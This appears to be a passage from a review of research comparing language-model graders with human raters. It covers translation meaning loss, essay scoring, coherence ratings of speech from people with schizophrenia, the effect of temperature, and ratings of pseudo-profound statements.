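The translation half of M-GATE collects graded scores from models and compares them with people's. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, which often loses some of the meaning. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" can return as "the concerns were dismissed," which is fluent but no longer shows who dismissed them. Three small models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) compared each result with the original and scored the surviving meaning from 1 to 5. The test measures lost meaning, not coherence, and the researchers did not set the amount of loss in advance.

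To check the scores, three professional linguists rated 300 of the same pairs with the same rubric. The results appeared in August 2026.

| Agreement within each panel | Three models | Three linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Average correlation between two raters | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Two raters give the same score | 59% | 51% |
| Two raters are within one point | 92% | 79% |

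The models agreed with one another more than the linguists agreed among themselves. This doesn't mean the models were more accurate, since they may share tendencies that people lack. Scores from a single model and a single linguist correlated at about 0.65 on average, slightly below the figure for two linguists.

The average of the three models correlated with the average of the three linguists at 0.78. Burkert and colleagues point out that this is at least as high as the 0.71 between individual linguists, but the comparison flatters the models because it sets panel averages against single ratings. The standard formula for averaging predicts how well two panels of three such linguists would agree:

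$$\frac{3(0.71)}{1+2(0.71)} = 0.88$$

The model panel is therefore a useful substitute for the linguists, but probably not as good as a second panel of linguists.

The models scored 0.21 points lower than the linguists on average. Adding 0.21 to every model score would not make the two panels agree, because the mean absolute error was 0.69. The offset also varied with the intermediate language in the round-trip translation, from around −0.3 for languages with plenty of training data to zero for those with very little.

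The 300 pairs were spread evenly across the scale, whereas most translations in ordinary use score near the top. This wider range of quality probably makes it easier to get a high correlation than in everyday scoring, although Burkert and colleagues consider the test stricter.

### When scores stop moving

An early experiment by Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, gives the clearest example of a score out of proportion to the damage. In the undated test, Jolley and a co-author misspelled a growing share of the words in a passage and asked GPT-4, an unspecified version of Claude, and Mixtral (an open model from the French company Mistral) to score the errors from 0 to 10. A 3 meant that 30% of the words were misspelled, and a 10 meant that all of them were.

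GPT-4's median score was 10, the top of the scale, for every version with at least 10% of its words misspelled. Claude's scores were slightly closer to the correct values but varied widely between runs, and it sometimes gave scores of 1 to 4 when 80% of the words were misspelled. Mixtral's scores came closest to rising linearly with the share of misspelled words.

There were no human raters, and estimating a percentage is closer to counting than to judging quality. People might also overestimate it if they had to answer at a glance. It is also reasonable for a quality score to level off as damage increases, because a passage with half its words misspelled is already close to unusable. But a grader that reaches its limit at 10% damage can't distinguish a careless draft from a garbled one.

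Arize later repeated the test on GPT-5-nano and other newer models. According to Plushcap's *September 2025 Summaries* (2025), a third-party digest, the scores were somewhat more consistent but still tended to plateau.

Scores can also fall too slowly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), DeepSeek R1 graded explanations that fact-checking models wrote from intact or corrupted evidence. Average scores for Llama's explanations ranged from 19 out of 25 with intact English evidence to 7.85 with heavily falsified Romanian evidence. Within each language, heavier corruption lowered the scores, but often by less than it lowered the fact-checkers' accuracy. The grader may have missed subtler lapses in reasoning, or the corruption may have harmed the verdicts more than the reasoning.

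### Essays marked too low

School essays contain many errors made by the students themselves rather than added by researchers. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) used ASAP, a public collection of essays with scores from human raters. One task asked eighth graders to write a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers, and the raters scored each letter from 1 to 6. Across 1,783 letters, the two human raters' scores averaged 4.26 and 4.27. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores averaged 1.90, and those from Meta's Llama 2 70B averaged 3.62.

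ChatGPT also ran on GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiment, where it accepted most of the ungrammatical sentences. So the same family of models can be far too lenient on one task and far too harsh on another.

Adding 2.4 points to each of GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores would not have fixed most of the problem, because the model also ordered the letters poorly. Its scores correlated with those of the two human raters at only 0.23 and 0.21, while the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.72. Letters that people scored from 1 to 2 got an average of 1.21 from the model, and letters that people scored from 4 to 6 got an average of 2.01. The model's averages therefore differed by less than one point, at the bottom of the scale, across nearly the whole range of human scores. Such harshness leads to saturation, because a grader that gives an ordinary essay a 2 has almost no room to mark a bad one lower.

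Part of the trouble was that the prompt didn't show how people use the scale. When Kundu and Barbosa added two scored essays as examples, the correlations on a set of 100 letters rose from 0.36 to 0.65 and from 0.39 to 0.59.

Newer models rank essays much better than older ones but still score them too low. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 11 models scored 1,400 ASAP essays from four tasks. Five were Claude models, and none came from OpenAI. The best model's scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the task, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a second human rater. All 11 models scored lower than the human raters on every task, by averages ranging from 12% to 31% of the scale. The two human raters differed by about 1%.

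Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest. On the letters about computers, it scored about 2.1 points too low, nearly as far off as GPT-3.5 Turbo had been, although the prompts and samples of letters differed. Claude Opus 4.5 was about one point too low.

To see how many letters would fail because of this harshness, Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and used one human rater's verdicts as the standard. The other human rater wrongly failed 4% of the letters, while the median model wrongly failed 66%.

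A fixed correction would help, but the right correction can depend on the essay's quality. On the letters, all 11 models scored strong essays more harshly than weak ones. On a set of long narratives the pattern reversed, and on another task it disappeared.

### Noticing a fault and measuring it

Finding a fault in a text and deciding how many points to deduct for it are separate steps. The deduction depends on the rubric and on how raters usually apply it, so a grader can be good at finding faults and poor at scoring them.

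GPT-3.5 Turbo had to explain its scores, so Kundu and Barbosa could compare what it wrote about spelling with the marks it gave.

| Explanation for the letter | Letters | Average misspelled words | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention spelling errors | 1,546 | 8.2 | 1.91 |
| Mentions them | 65 | 12.1 | 1.91 |
| Mentions "several", "numerous" or the like | 172 | 13.5 | 1.78 |

The model's comments matched the errors reasonably well, although they missed misspellings in most letters. The scores hardly changed. The average was the same when the comments simply mentioned spelling errors, and 0.13 points lower on a scale from 1 to 6 when they emphasized them. The model already gave most letters about a 2, so it had little room to lower the scores further.

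A small penalty may be right here, because the rubric for these letters covers reasons, details, organization and awareness of the audience, but not spelling. The human raters' scores rose slightly with the number of misspelled words, at correlations of 0.14 and 0.16, probably because longer letters scored higher and had room for more errors. Scores correlated with length at 0.74 and 0.75. Kundu and Barbosa suggest that the raters didn't reward length itself, and that better writers wrote more in the time available.

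GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores correlated with length at only 0.20 and with misspelled words at −0.12. Its larger disagreement with people was therefore over long, well-developed letters rather than spelling. The human raters gave these letters high marks despite their errors, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored them only slightly higher than the rest.

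## Disordered speech rated by experts and by GPT models

Some people with schizophrenia are hard to follow because their answers can drift away from the question, skip steps or break into fragments. Psychiatrists call this thought disorder and have long rated its severity from speech. Their ratings make a good test for AI graders because the incoherence is natural and the human raters are trained. However, nobody knows in advance exactly what is wrong with such a passage, unlike one whose sentences an experimenter has shuffled, so the experts' scores have to serve as the standard.

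In *Assessing dimensions of thought disorder with large language models* (2024), Pugh, Chandler and colleagues had three chat models score passages that two experts had scored with the same rubric. They ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in October 2023 and again in February 2024, and Meta's Llama 3 70B in July 2024. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the study did not test Claude.

### Cinderella and the laundry

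The passages came from a study published in 2007. An interviewer asked 26 patients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, and 25 people without one, to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how people do laundry. Speakers could talk as long as they liked. One person in the comparison group has no Cinderella story on record, which leaves 101 transcripts. Both tasks have an expected order, so a listener can tell when a step is missing or out of place.

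Two experts, who didn't know which speakers were patients, rated every response from 1 to 7 for coherence, content (how much of the expected material the speaker covered) and tangentiality (how far the speaker strayed from the point). Higher scores meant worse speech. The experts agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.85 for coherence, 0.97 for content and 0.94 for tangentiality. Pugh and colleagues used the average of the experts' ratings as the standard for the models.

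Many of the passages were only mildly incoherent. In one published sample, a patient describes doing laundry in a muddled order and says to "put it in the washing machine or in the dryer I mean". The experts gave this a 3.5 for coherence, although a listener could probably still follow it well enough to do the laundry. A tidier account from the comparison group got a 1. In the two sample Cinderella stories, the patient and the other speaker got identical scores for content and tangentiality and differed only in coherence, where the patient got a 3 and the other speaker a 1.5. Telling these stories apart is much harder than telling a shuffled text from an intact one.

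Clinicians scored the overall severity of each patient's thought disorder from a separate clinical interview. The experts' coherence ratings correlated with those scores at 0.59 for Cinderella and 0.64 for laundry. The coherence of a two-minute story is therefore related to a patient's condition, but even an expert's rating of it can't replace the interview.

### A prompt borrowed from an English test

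The prompt had four parts: a description of the task and the required output, the experts' rubric, more specific guidelines for rating and formatting, and the interviewer's question with the transcript. It included no scored examples. The models had to return a rating and an explanation.

Pugh and colleagues adapted this design from *Automated Evaluation of Written Discourse Coherence Using GPT-4* (2023). In that study, Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein, all at the language-learning company Duolingo, had GPT-4 rate the coherence of 500 short pieces that people had written in five minutes for an English test. They set six of the pieces aside as scored examples for the prompt. The scale ran from 1 to 6, and experienced language teachers supplied the human ratings.

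They measured agreement mainly with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large misses more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O is the observed share of texts to which one rater gives score i and the other gives score j, and E is the share expected by chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. GPT-4 scored 0.81 on this measure when it gave its rating before its explanation, but only 0.43 on ordinary kappa, which counts all disagreements equally. The figures differ because GPT-4 matched the human rating exactly for only 56% of the texts but came within one point for 96%.

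Two teachers who independently rated 80 pieces reached a weighted kappa of 0.93 and gave the same score 72% of the time. GPT-4's agreement was well below that level but far above the 0.39 reached by a simple statistical model using older measures of coherence. The pieces were spread about evenly from beginner to expert English, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

GPT-4 avoided the ends of the scale. It gave a 2 to most of the pieces that the teachers had given a 1, so it was least accurate on the most incoherent writing. When the ratings differed, GPT-4's were slightly lower on average (3.17 against 3.41), and its explanations mentioned spelling 43% of the time, compared with 30% when the ratings matched. Naismith and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was oversensitive to misspellings because a person can often recognize the intended word when the model can't. The transcripts of Cinderella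 and the laundry largely avoid this problem because the speakers didn't write them.

Pugh and colleagues asked for explanations because they read the earlier work as showing that explanations improve accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-4's weighted kappa on the English test was 0.78 with ratings alone and 0.81 or 0.82 with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

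### Agreement with the experts

For comparison, Pugh and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model for each quality, using measures of language from earlier research. Each model predicted a transcript's rating after training on the human ratings of all the other transcripts. The chat models had no such training data and relied on the rubric.

The table gives correlations with the experts' ratings when the researchers set the models to vary as little as possible between runs.

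| Model | Cinderella: coherence | Cinderella: content | Cinderella: tangentiality | Laundry: coherence | Laundry: content | Laundry: tangentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The chat models beat the baseline everywhere except on tangentiality in the Cinderella stories. But Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline was weak, perhaps because it had only about 50 transcripts per task to learn from. They chose not to improve it after seeing the results, because tuning it on the same data would have made it look better than it was.

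According to the paper's abstract, the models' ratings "matched favorably" with the experts', but the correlations are only moderate. For coherence, the two experts' intraclass correlation was 0.85, while the models' correlations with the experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. Even if 0.85 is the reliability of the two experts' average rating, a single expert's reliability would be about 0.74, still above the models' range. The gap is widest for the content of the Cinderella stories, where the experts agreed almost perfectly and the models' correlations with them ranged from 0.37 to 0.49 across all settings. Judging content may be close to checking which events a speaker included, which two careful people will do in nearly the same way.

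The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 50 stories. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 is roughly 0.37 to 0.75. The data therefore can't establish whether GPT-4 or Llama 3 is the better rater, or whether either model agrees more closely with the experts on laundry than on Cinderella.

Answer length is unlikely to explain most of this agreement, though a model could get some of it just by marking down short answers. The patients' Cinderella stories averaged 237 words and the other group's 452. The laundry answers were much closer in length, at 139 and 162 words, yet the chat models agreed with the experts more on those.

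Pugh and colleagues report only correlations for the models, which would not show whether the models score consistently higher or lower than the experts. A clinic that wanted to refer everyone above a certain score would need to know this.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Pugh and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If p(s) is the model's original probability for a score s, the probability at temperature T is:

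$$p_T(s)=\frac{p(s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{r}p(r)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. If a passage has a probability of 0.1 for a score of 2, 0.6 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 4, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.02, 0.78 and 0.20, so the model gives a 3 more often. At 0, it always picks the most likely token, apart from small technical variations.

The researchers had each model rate every transcript twice at three temperatures and correlated the first set of ratings with the second. They then repeated the coherence ratings for Cinderella 25 more times and recorded the gap between each story's highest and lowest ratings.

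| Model | Two runs at temperature 0 | Two runs at 0.5 | Two runs at 1 | Average gap over 25 runs at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 2.38 points |
| GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.21 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.54 points |

The correlations are averages over the three qualities for the Cinderella stories, and the results for the laundry answers were similar. At a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's first set of ratings poorly predicted its second. A typical story's highest and lowest ratings were more than two points apart on a seven-point scale, enough to change a speaker's rating from nearly normal to clearly disordered.

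At the time, a temperature of 1 was also the default in OpenAI's web interface and API. Pugh and colleagues point out that many studies using GPT models don't report the temperature. Some of their results may not replicate for this reason alone, particularly those that rely on a single GPT-3.5 rating per text.

Temperature affected accuracy less than consistency. Across the three qualities, GPT-3.5's average correlation with the experts on Cinderella fell from 0.48 at a temperature of 0 to 0.37 at 1. The averages for GPT-4 and Llama 3 hardly changed, going from 0.48 to 0.49 and from 0.47 to 0.46. Llama 3 gave the same coherence ratings twice at temperature 0, but they correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.57.

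### The tradeoff between accuracy and consistency

The researchers averaged the 25 ratings of each Cinderella story, and the averages were usually more accurate than the individual runs. At a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's average beat all 25 of its runs and GPT-4's beat 84%. Llama 3's ratings had little variation to remove, and its average beat 60% to 68% of its runs, depending on the temperature. Averaging GPT-4's runs at a temperature of 1 gave the highest correlation with the experts' coherence ratings, 0.639.

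Pugh and colleagues report that individual ratings are steadier at a low temperature, but averaged ratings are more accurate at a high temperature.

The likely reason is that a low temperature discards information. Suppose a model's most likely rating for two stories is a 3, but it gives the first story a 30% chance of a 4 and the second a 30% chance of a 2. At temperature 0, both stories get a 3 every time. At temperature 1, their averages over many runs are about 3.3 and 2.7, and the model ranks the second story as more coherent. Averaging repeated runs therefore approximates the probability-weighted score that G-EVAL calculates directly.

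Pugh and colleagues compare the 25 runs to 25 raters pooling their judgments, and conclude that more variation among raters makes the pooled result more accurate. Their data don't support this as a general rule, since GPT-4 produced the most accurate average even though GPT-3.5 varied far more. Variation helps when it reflects real doubt about a passage, but random noise only adds error that averaging must remove. Twenty-five runs of one model also share the same biases, unlike 25 separate people.

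For a single rating, a low temperature is therefore safer, especially with an erratic model. Someone who can run the model many times can use a higher temperature and average the ratings. In the two-run test, GPT-4's coherence ratings at a temperature of 1 correlated with the experts' at 0.54. Averaging 25 runs added only about 0.1, which is well within the uncertainty for 50 stories.

### Perplexity in place of a rating

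Researchers measured incoherent speech by computer long before chat models existed. Their software turned each word or sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar each one was to the next. They assumed that disordered speech makes bigger jumps in meaning.

*Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring coherence by the similarity between words can fail badly. By one common method, neighboring words in "A fox jumped over the tree" have an average similarity of 0.160. Scrambling the sentence into "fox tree jumped over the a" raises the average to 0.194, which wrongly ranks the nonsense as more coherent. Similarity also rose when it was measured with BERT and GPT-2, two language models that take context into account.

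The team then compared 131 automatic measures with human coherence ratings of about 6,300 ordinary texts in English, Chinese and Danish. Only six measures correlated with the ratings in all three languages, and all six did so weakly. The strongest result for any of the six was a correlation of −0.36 between the English ratings and perplexity, calculated with a Mistral model. This means that people tended to find less predictable texts less coherent.

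Human raters detected the difference that most of these measures missed. In the same study, 94 speakers described pictures, and raters who didn't know their diagnoses scored the descriptions for coherence. They rated descriptions by people in a first episode of psychosis as clearly less coherent than those by healthy speakers. The drop was smaller for people with chronic schizophrenia and not statistically significant for people at high risk.

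An average over a whole text can hide a brief lapse, so some researchers calculate perplexity in a short window that moves along the transcript a little at a time. In 2025, researchers used this method to track derailment, in which a speaker slips from one topic to another with little or no connection. Perplexity from small language models correlated with clinicians' derailment scores at up to 0.486, compared with 0.457 for a model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

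These correlations are somewhat lower than GPT-4's for coherence, but the speakers and clinical scales were different, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better. A small model can run on a hospital's own computer, which costs less and keeps patients' words private. It also uses no prompt, rubric or random sampling, so the same transcript always gets the same number and there is no tradeoff between accuracy and consistency. But someone would still have to work out which perplexity values correspond to mild or severe derailment on a clinical scale, and a rare name or an original phrase can also raise perplexity.

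A chat model reading a plain transcript also has no access to the speaker's pauses, which a clinician can hear. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), adding pauses to measures of meaning raised the correlation with the severity of thought disorder from 0.584 to 0.649.

### Scoring a whole clinical scale

Later studies have asked models to fill in complete clinical scales, some of which cover only thought disorder. Iannotta, Ceparano and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Thought and Language Disorder Scale in schizophrenia*, had a language model score 33 patients in Naples from recorded interviews. They don't name the model and had trained it for the task, so their results don't support definite conclusions about ChatGPT or Claude.

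The model's total scores agreed well with the clinicians', with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 on a version of the measure that counts consistent differences as disagreement. Because there were so few patients, the confidence interval is wide, from 0.42 to 0.94. The model rated patients as more disordered than the clinicians did, by 1.6 points according to the published overall averages (28.0 and 26.4). But the clinicians' published averages for the two patient groups imply an overall average of 24.4, so the true difference is probably about 3.6 points. Iannotta and colleagues suggest that the model may be more sensitive to subtle disturbances, or that clinicians become used to disordered speech and underrate it. Testing either explanation would require a standard independent of both the model and the clinicians.

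Agreement varied by type of incoherence, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 for derailment, 0.63 for tangentiality and 0.25 for logorrhea, or excessive talking. The model and the clinicians gave the same logorrhea score to 76% of patients, but few patients showed this symptom, so two raters could often match just by scoring it as absent. In *Prompt-based justification and scoring with large language models* (Francese and De Santis, 2026), a model scored 33 patients on the same scale. They may well be the same patients, since Francese leads the project behind the Naples study. The model detected whether a symptom was present with high accuracy for 26 of the 30 items. Francese and De Santis warn that for rare symptoms, such as invented words, the high figures often reflect only the symptom's absence.

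Clinicians' scales also differ in how they divide up incoherence. *Analysis of conceptual overlap among formal thought disorder rating scales in psychosis* (2025) reports that logorrhea on one scale is roughly the same as pressured speech on another, and that some scales use the same label for different things. A model that agrees with experts on one scale may therefore appear to disagree with experts who use another.

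In other studies, models score a patient's symptoms as a whole, including anxiety, hallucinations and low mood. This differs from scoring coherence, because a patient can describe a hallucination in clear sentences. The model then needs to understand what the patient reports, and the quality of the speech may hardly matter. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reached intraclass correlations of 0.87 and 0.84 with psychiatrists who rated patients' distress. Bowthorpe (2026), in *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study*, reports that some of 11 models identified people at risk of psychosis with about 80% accuracy. Neither result shows how well a model can judge incoherent speech.

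In a large study, *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 24 symptoms from interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia. For the more structured English interviews, the intraclass correlation for total scores was 0.73, close to the 0.70 that an older study had reported for human raters. However, the 0.73 comes from a form of the statistic that ignores consistent differences between raters and applies to an average of ratings. The equivalent for a single rating is about 0.58, the same as the ordinary correlation in the paper. The older study doesn't specify which form it used.

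In those interviews, o3-mini scored three symptoms least accurately. It overestimated conceptual disorganization, the symptom closest to incoherence, and underestimated anxiety and depression. Overall, it did better on symptoms that patients report than on symptoms that an interviewer has to observe. It may have overestimated disorganization because it took some of the hesitations, false starts and half-finished sentences of ordinary talk for signs of disorder, but Chen and colleagues don't test that explanation.

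### Does the rubric do the work?

Pugh and colleagues gave every model a detailed rubric that earlier researchers had written for the same study. A person who pastes a rambling passage into ChatGPT and asks for a coherence score supplies no such rubric. Because Pugh and colleagues never ran the models without the rubric, their results can't show how much of the agreement depends on it.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of definitions, though on ratings of symptoms instead of coherence. The researchers filmed three interviews in German with an actor who simulated depression, mania and schizophrenia. Ten models read the transcripts and marked each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess, with and without the official definitions. A group of 108 clinicians,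 mostly early in their careers, did the same task from the videos. The standard was the verdict of three senior psychiatrists.

| Rater | Schizophrenia, no definitions | Schizophrenia, definitions | All three interviews, no definitions | All three interviews, definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 49% | 67% | 62% |

The clinicians, who had the manual available, judged 58% of the symptoms correctly in the schizophrenia interview and 68% overall. That interview was the hardest of the three for them and, on average, for the models. The definitions slightly improved GPT-5.1's accuracy but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's, mostly because Claude's accuracy on the depression interview fell from 84% to 68%. Lenz and colleagues caution that three interviews are too few to rank the models, and some of these differences may be noise.

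GPT-5.1 also made different mistakes from the clinicians. It often marked a symptom as impossible to assess when the senior psychiatrists had judged it absent, while the clinicians tended to give a rating even when the interview provided too little information. Some of GPT-5.1's caution was reasonable, since a transcript doesn't show a patient's restlessness or blunted expression. But it was also more cautious than the clinicians about symptoms that can be assessed without watching the patient, so the missing video doesn't fully explain its caution.

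## Profound-sounding sentences that mean nothing

Listeners usually notice disordered speech at once, even when they struggle to say what is wrong with it. Some empty sentences are harder to notice because they are smooth, grammatical and solemn. Psychologists had collected human ratings of such sentences before chat models existed, and in 2023 a research team gave the same sentences to GPT-4 and five open models.

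### Making and rating the sentences

*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) studied statements that seem to have a deep meaning but have none. Most of the statements came from two websites that generate them automatically. One site uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, who writes books on spirituality and alternative medicine, and the other uses a list of New Age vocabulary. Both sites put randomly chosen words into a grammatical frame, producing sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena."

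The grammar matters because nobody would look for wisdom in the same words if they were scrambled. A sentence with a subject, a verb and an object appears to make a claim, and a charitable reader may try to work out what that claim is.

In the experiment that the 2023 team later copied, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 198 Americans online and analyzed the answers of 187, after removing those who admitted to answering at random. Participants rated 30 statements on a scale where 1 meant "not at all profound", 2 "somewhat", 3 "fairly", 4 "definitely" and 5 "very profound". Only 20 of the statements came from the websites. The other ten were real tweets by Chopra, which the researchers had picked for their vagueness. The tweets averaged 2.77 and the generated statements 2.46, so the average for all 30 was:

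$$\frac{20(2.46)+10(2.77)}{30} = 2.56$$

Whether the tweets belong in the set is debatable, since a person wrote them and presumably meant something.

In a later experiment, 114 other people rated a mixture of empty, mundane and motivational statements.

| Kind of statement | Example | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mundane | "Newborn babies require constant attention" | 1.44 |
| Empty (generated statements and tweets) | "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" | 2.72 |
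| Motivational | "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 3.05 |

People rated the motivational quotations only a third of a point above the empty statements, so a grader could match these ratings closely while barely distinguishing between the two.

### GPT-4 above the midpoint

In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B, Tk-Instruct 11B and two versions of Llama 2 13B to rate the 30 empty statements, ten mundane ones and ten motivational ones on the same five-point scale. They wrote ten prompts, one of which repeated the instructions given to people. They ran the models at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.7 and repeated each experiment 20 times. They did not test any Claude model.

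GPT-4 gave the empty statements an average score of 3.70, which is 1.14 points above the human average of 2.56. Individual participants' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so GPT-4's average was nearly one and a half standard deviations above the human one. Only a few people score the statements that high.

People's average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 3, and GPT-4's was above it. Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat a rating below 3 as a judgment that a statement isn't profound, and conclude that people recognized the statements as empty while GPT-4 did not. But a 2 on this scale means "somewhat profound", and only a 1 means that a statement has no depth. When a group of students gave ten of the generated statements an average of 2.6, Pennycook and colleagues concluded that the students had largely failed to notice that the statements were empty. A safer conclusion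 is that people rated the statements fairly generously and GPT-4 rated them even more generously.

GPT-4's training data could have included the statements, since they and articles mocking them had been online for years. To check, the team made 30 new statements by the original method and another 30 by replacing some of the nouns in the old ones with related nouns. The ratings did not differ, so memory of the original sentences is unlikely to explain the result. The replacement method did not reliably produce meaningless statements, though. The paper's example from that set, "Forgiveness means letting go of the hope for a better past", makes good sense.

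The models' ratings broadly followed the human order, with mundane statements lowest, motivational ones highest and empty ones in between. They also tracked some differences between individual statements. After accounting for the kind of statement, the prompt and the temperature, each additional point in a model's rating was associated with a human average 0.15 points higher.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues call this relationship strong, but 0.15 is a slope and doesn't show how closely the two sets of ratings agree. In an ordinary regression, the test statistic t and its degrees of freedom give the correlation that remains after accounting for the other factors:

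$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+df}}$$

The models shared some of people's preferences among the statements, but the strength of this agreement is unclear because one of two figures in the paper must be a misprint. The published t of 4.31, with 939 degrees of freedom, gives a weak correlation of 0.14. The published standard error of 0.004 implies a t of about 37, which would give a correlation of nearly 0.8.

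### Generosity across the board

A grader could overrate empty statements because it overrates everything or because it doesn't notice that they are empty. Pennycook and colleagues proposed the same two explanations for people, who may expect any statement to be meaningful or may not realize that a vague one needs extra scrutiny. They found signs of the first explanation in 22 participants who rated mundane statements unusually high and also rated the empty ones higher than other participants did.

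GPT-4's results fit the first explanation. Herrera-Berg and colleagues tested whether the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's depended on the kind of statement, and found no significant difference (p = 0.39). GPT-4 also overrated mundane statements, such as remarks about newborn babies. If it rated every kind 1.14 points higher than people did, it gave the mundane statements about 2.6, roughly what people gave the meaningless ones. The test included only ten mundane and ten motivational statements, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but it doesn't support the idea that GPT-4 overrated nonsense in particular.

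Most of the open models had this weakness. Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the empty statements. Both versions of Llama 2 overrated all three kinds, but the empty ones most. Tk-Instruct, in contrast, gave low ratings even to the motivational quotations. Its developers had trained it on more than 1,600 tasks, some of which involved common sense, and Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that this training made it overcautious.

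Subtracting 1.14 from each of GPT-4's ratings would bring them close to people's, at least with the original prompt, but no single constant would correct Vicuna's.

### Examples that show the fault

Two of the ten prompts lowered GPT-4's average rating of the empty statements below the midpoint, where it no longer differed significantly from people's. One prompt included a single worked example, "This life is nothing short of a summoning rekindling of karmic complexity." It labeled the sentence as not profound and as "pseudo-profound bullshit", with an explanation that the combination of words had no meaning. The other prompt included three such examples.

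Six of the other prompts had GPT-4 compare each statement with an example of a mundane or motivational sentence, such as "Surfers are riding the waves", and give a low rating if the two seemed equally profound. These prompts did not lower the ratings of the empty statements. GPT-4 evidently needed either an example of an empty statement or a description of one. The experiment doesn't show which, because no prompt described empty statements without giving an example.

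The correction lowered GPT-4's ratings of the empty statements by about a point, which brought them in line with people's, but left its ratings of the mundane and motivational statements as high as before. The gap between its ratings of motivational quotations and empty statements therefore moved further from people's and was now about a point larger. This shows that GPT-4 could tell the kinds apart when the prompt told it what to look for, although its unprompted ratings hardly reflected the difference.

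The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human participants received no warning. Those who knew who Chopra was rated the generated statements 2.3 on average, compared with 2.6 for the rest. A warning like GPT-4's would probably have lowered human ratings too.

The other models responded less to the examples, and none began to rate the empty statements as people had. Examples also made little difference in *The Two Word Test* (2023), which asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard to rate 1,768 noun pairs from 0 to 4 for meaningfulness. Some pairs made sense, such as "baby boy", and others did not, such as "goat sky". All three models performed poorly compared with 150 human raters. When asked only whether a pair made sense, GPT-3.5 and Bard consistently accepted highly nonsensical pairs. GPT-4 did much better on that question but was still significantly worse than people.

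In a later round described by the University of South Carolina (2024), GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro were all still poor at rating the pairs. According to the Sun Journal, every model rated one nonsense pair as more meaningful than 95% of people would. Some models also rated sensible pairs lower than 95% of people would. Adding more examples to the instructions improved the ratings only slightly. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did best when the question was a simple yes or no, but both still did much worse than people.

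More recent evidence suggests that examples help most when a grader has a sizable offset to correct. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared short and detailed prompts on ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated how toxic sentences were and how positive or negative they were. The detailed prompts explained the scale, set out a procedure and gave examples with human ratings. They reduced the average size of the offset for toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, but made almost no difference for positive or negative feeling, where the models already agreed closely with people. All the sentences had a meaning, and the detailed prompts added more than just examples, so the study supports the general method but doesn't show that it works on nonsense.

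### Step-by-step reasoning and temperature

One prompt ended by telling the model to "think step by step", an instruction that often improves answers to reasoning problems. It did not significantly lower GPT-4's ratings of the empty statements. But the researchers let each model produce only one token, the rating itself, so GPT-4 could not write out any steps. The experiment therefore didn't test whether GPT-4 would have rated the statements differently if it had tried to paraphrase each one first.

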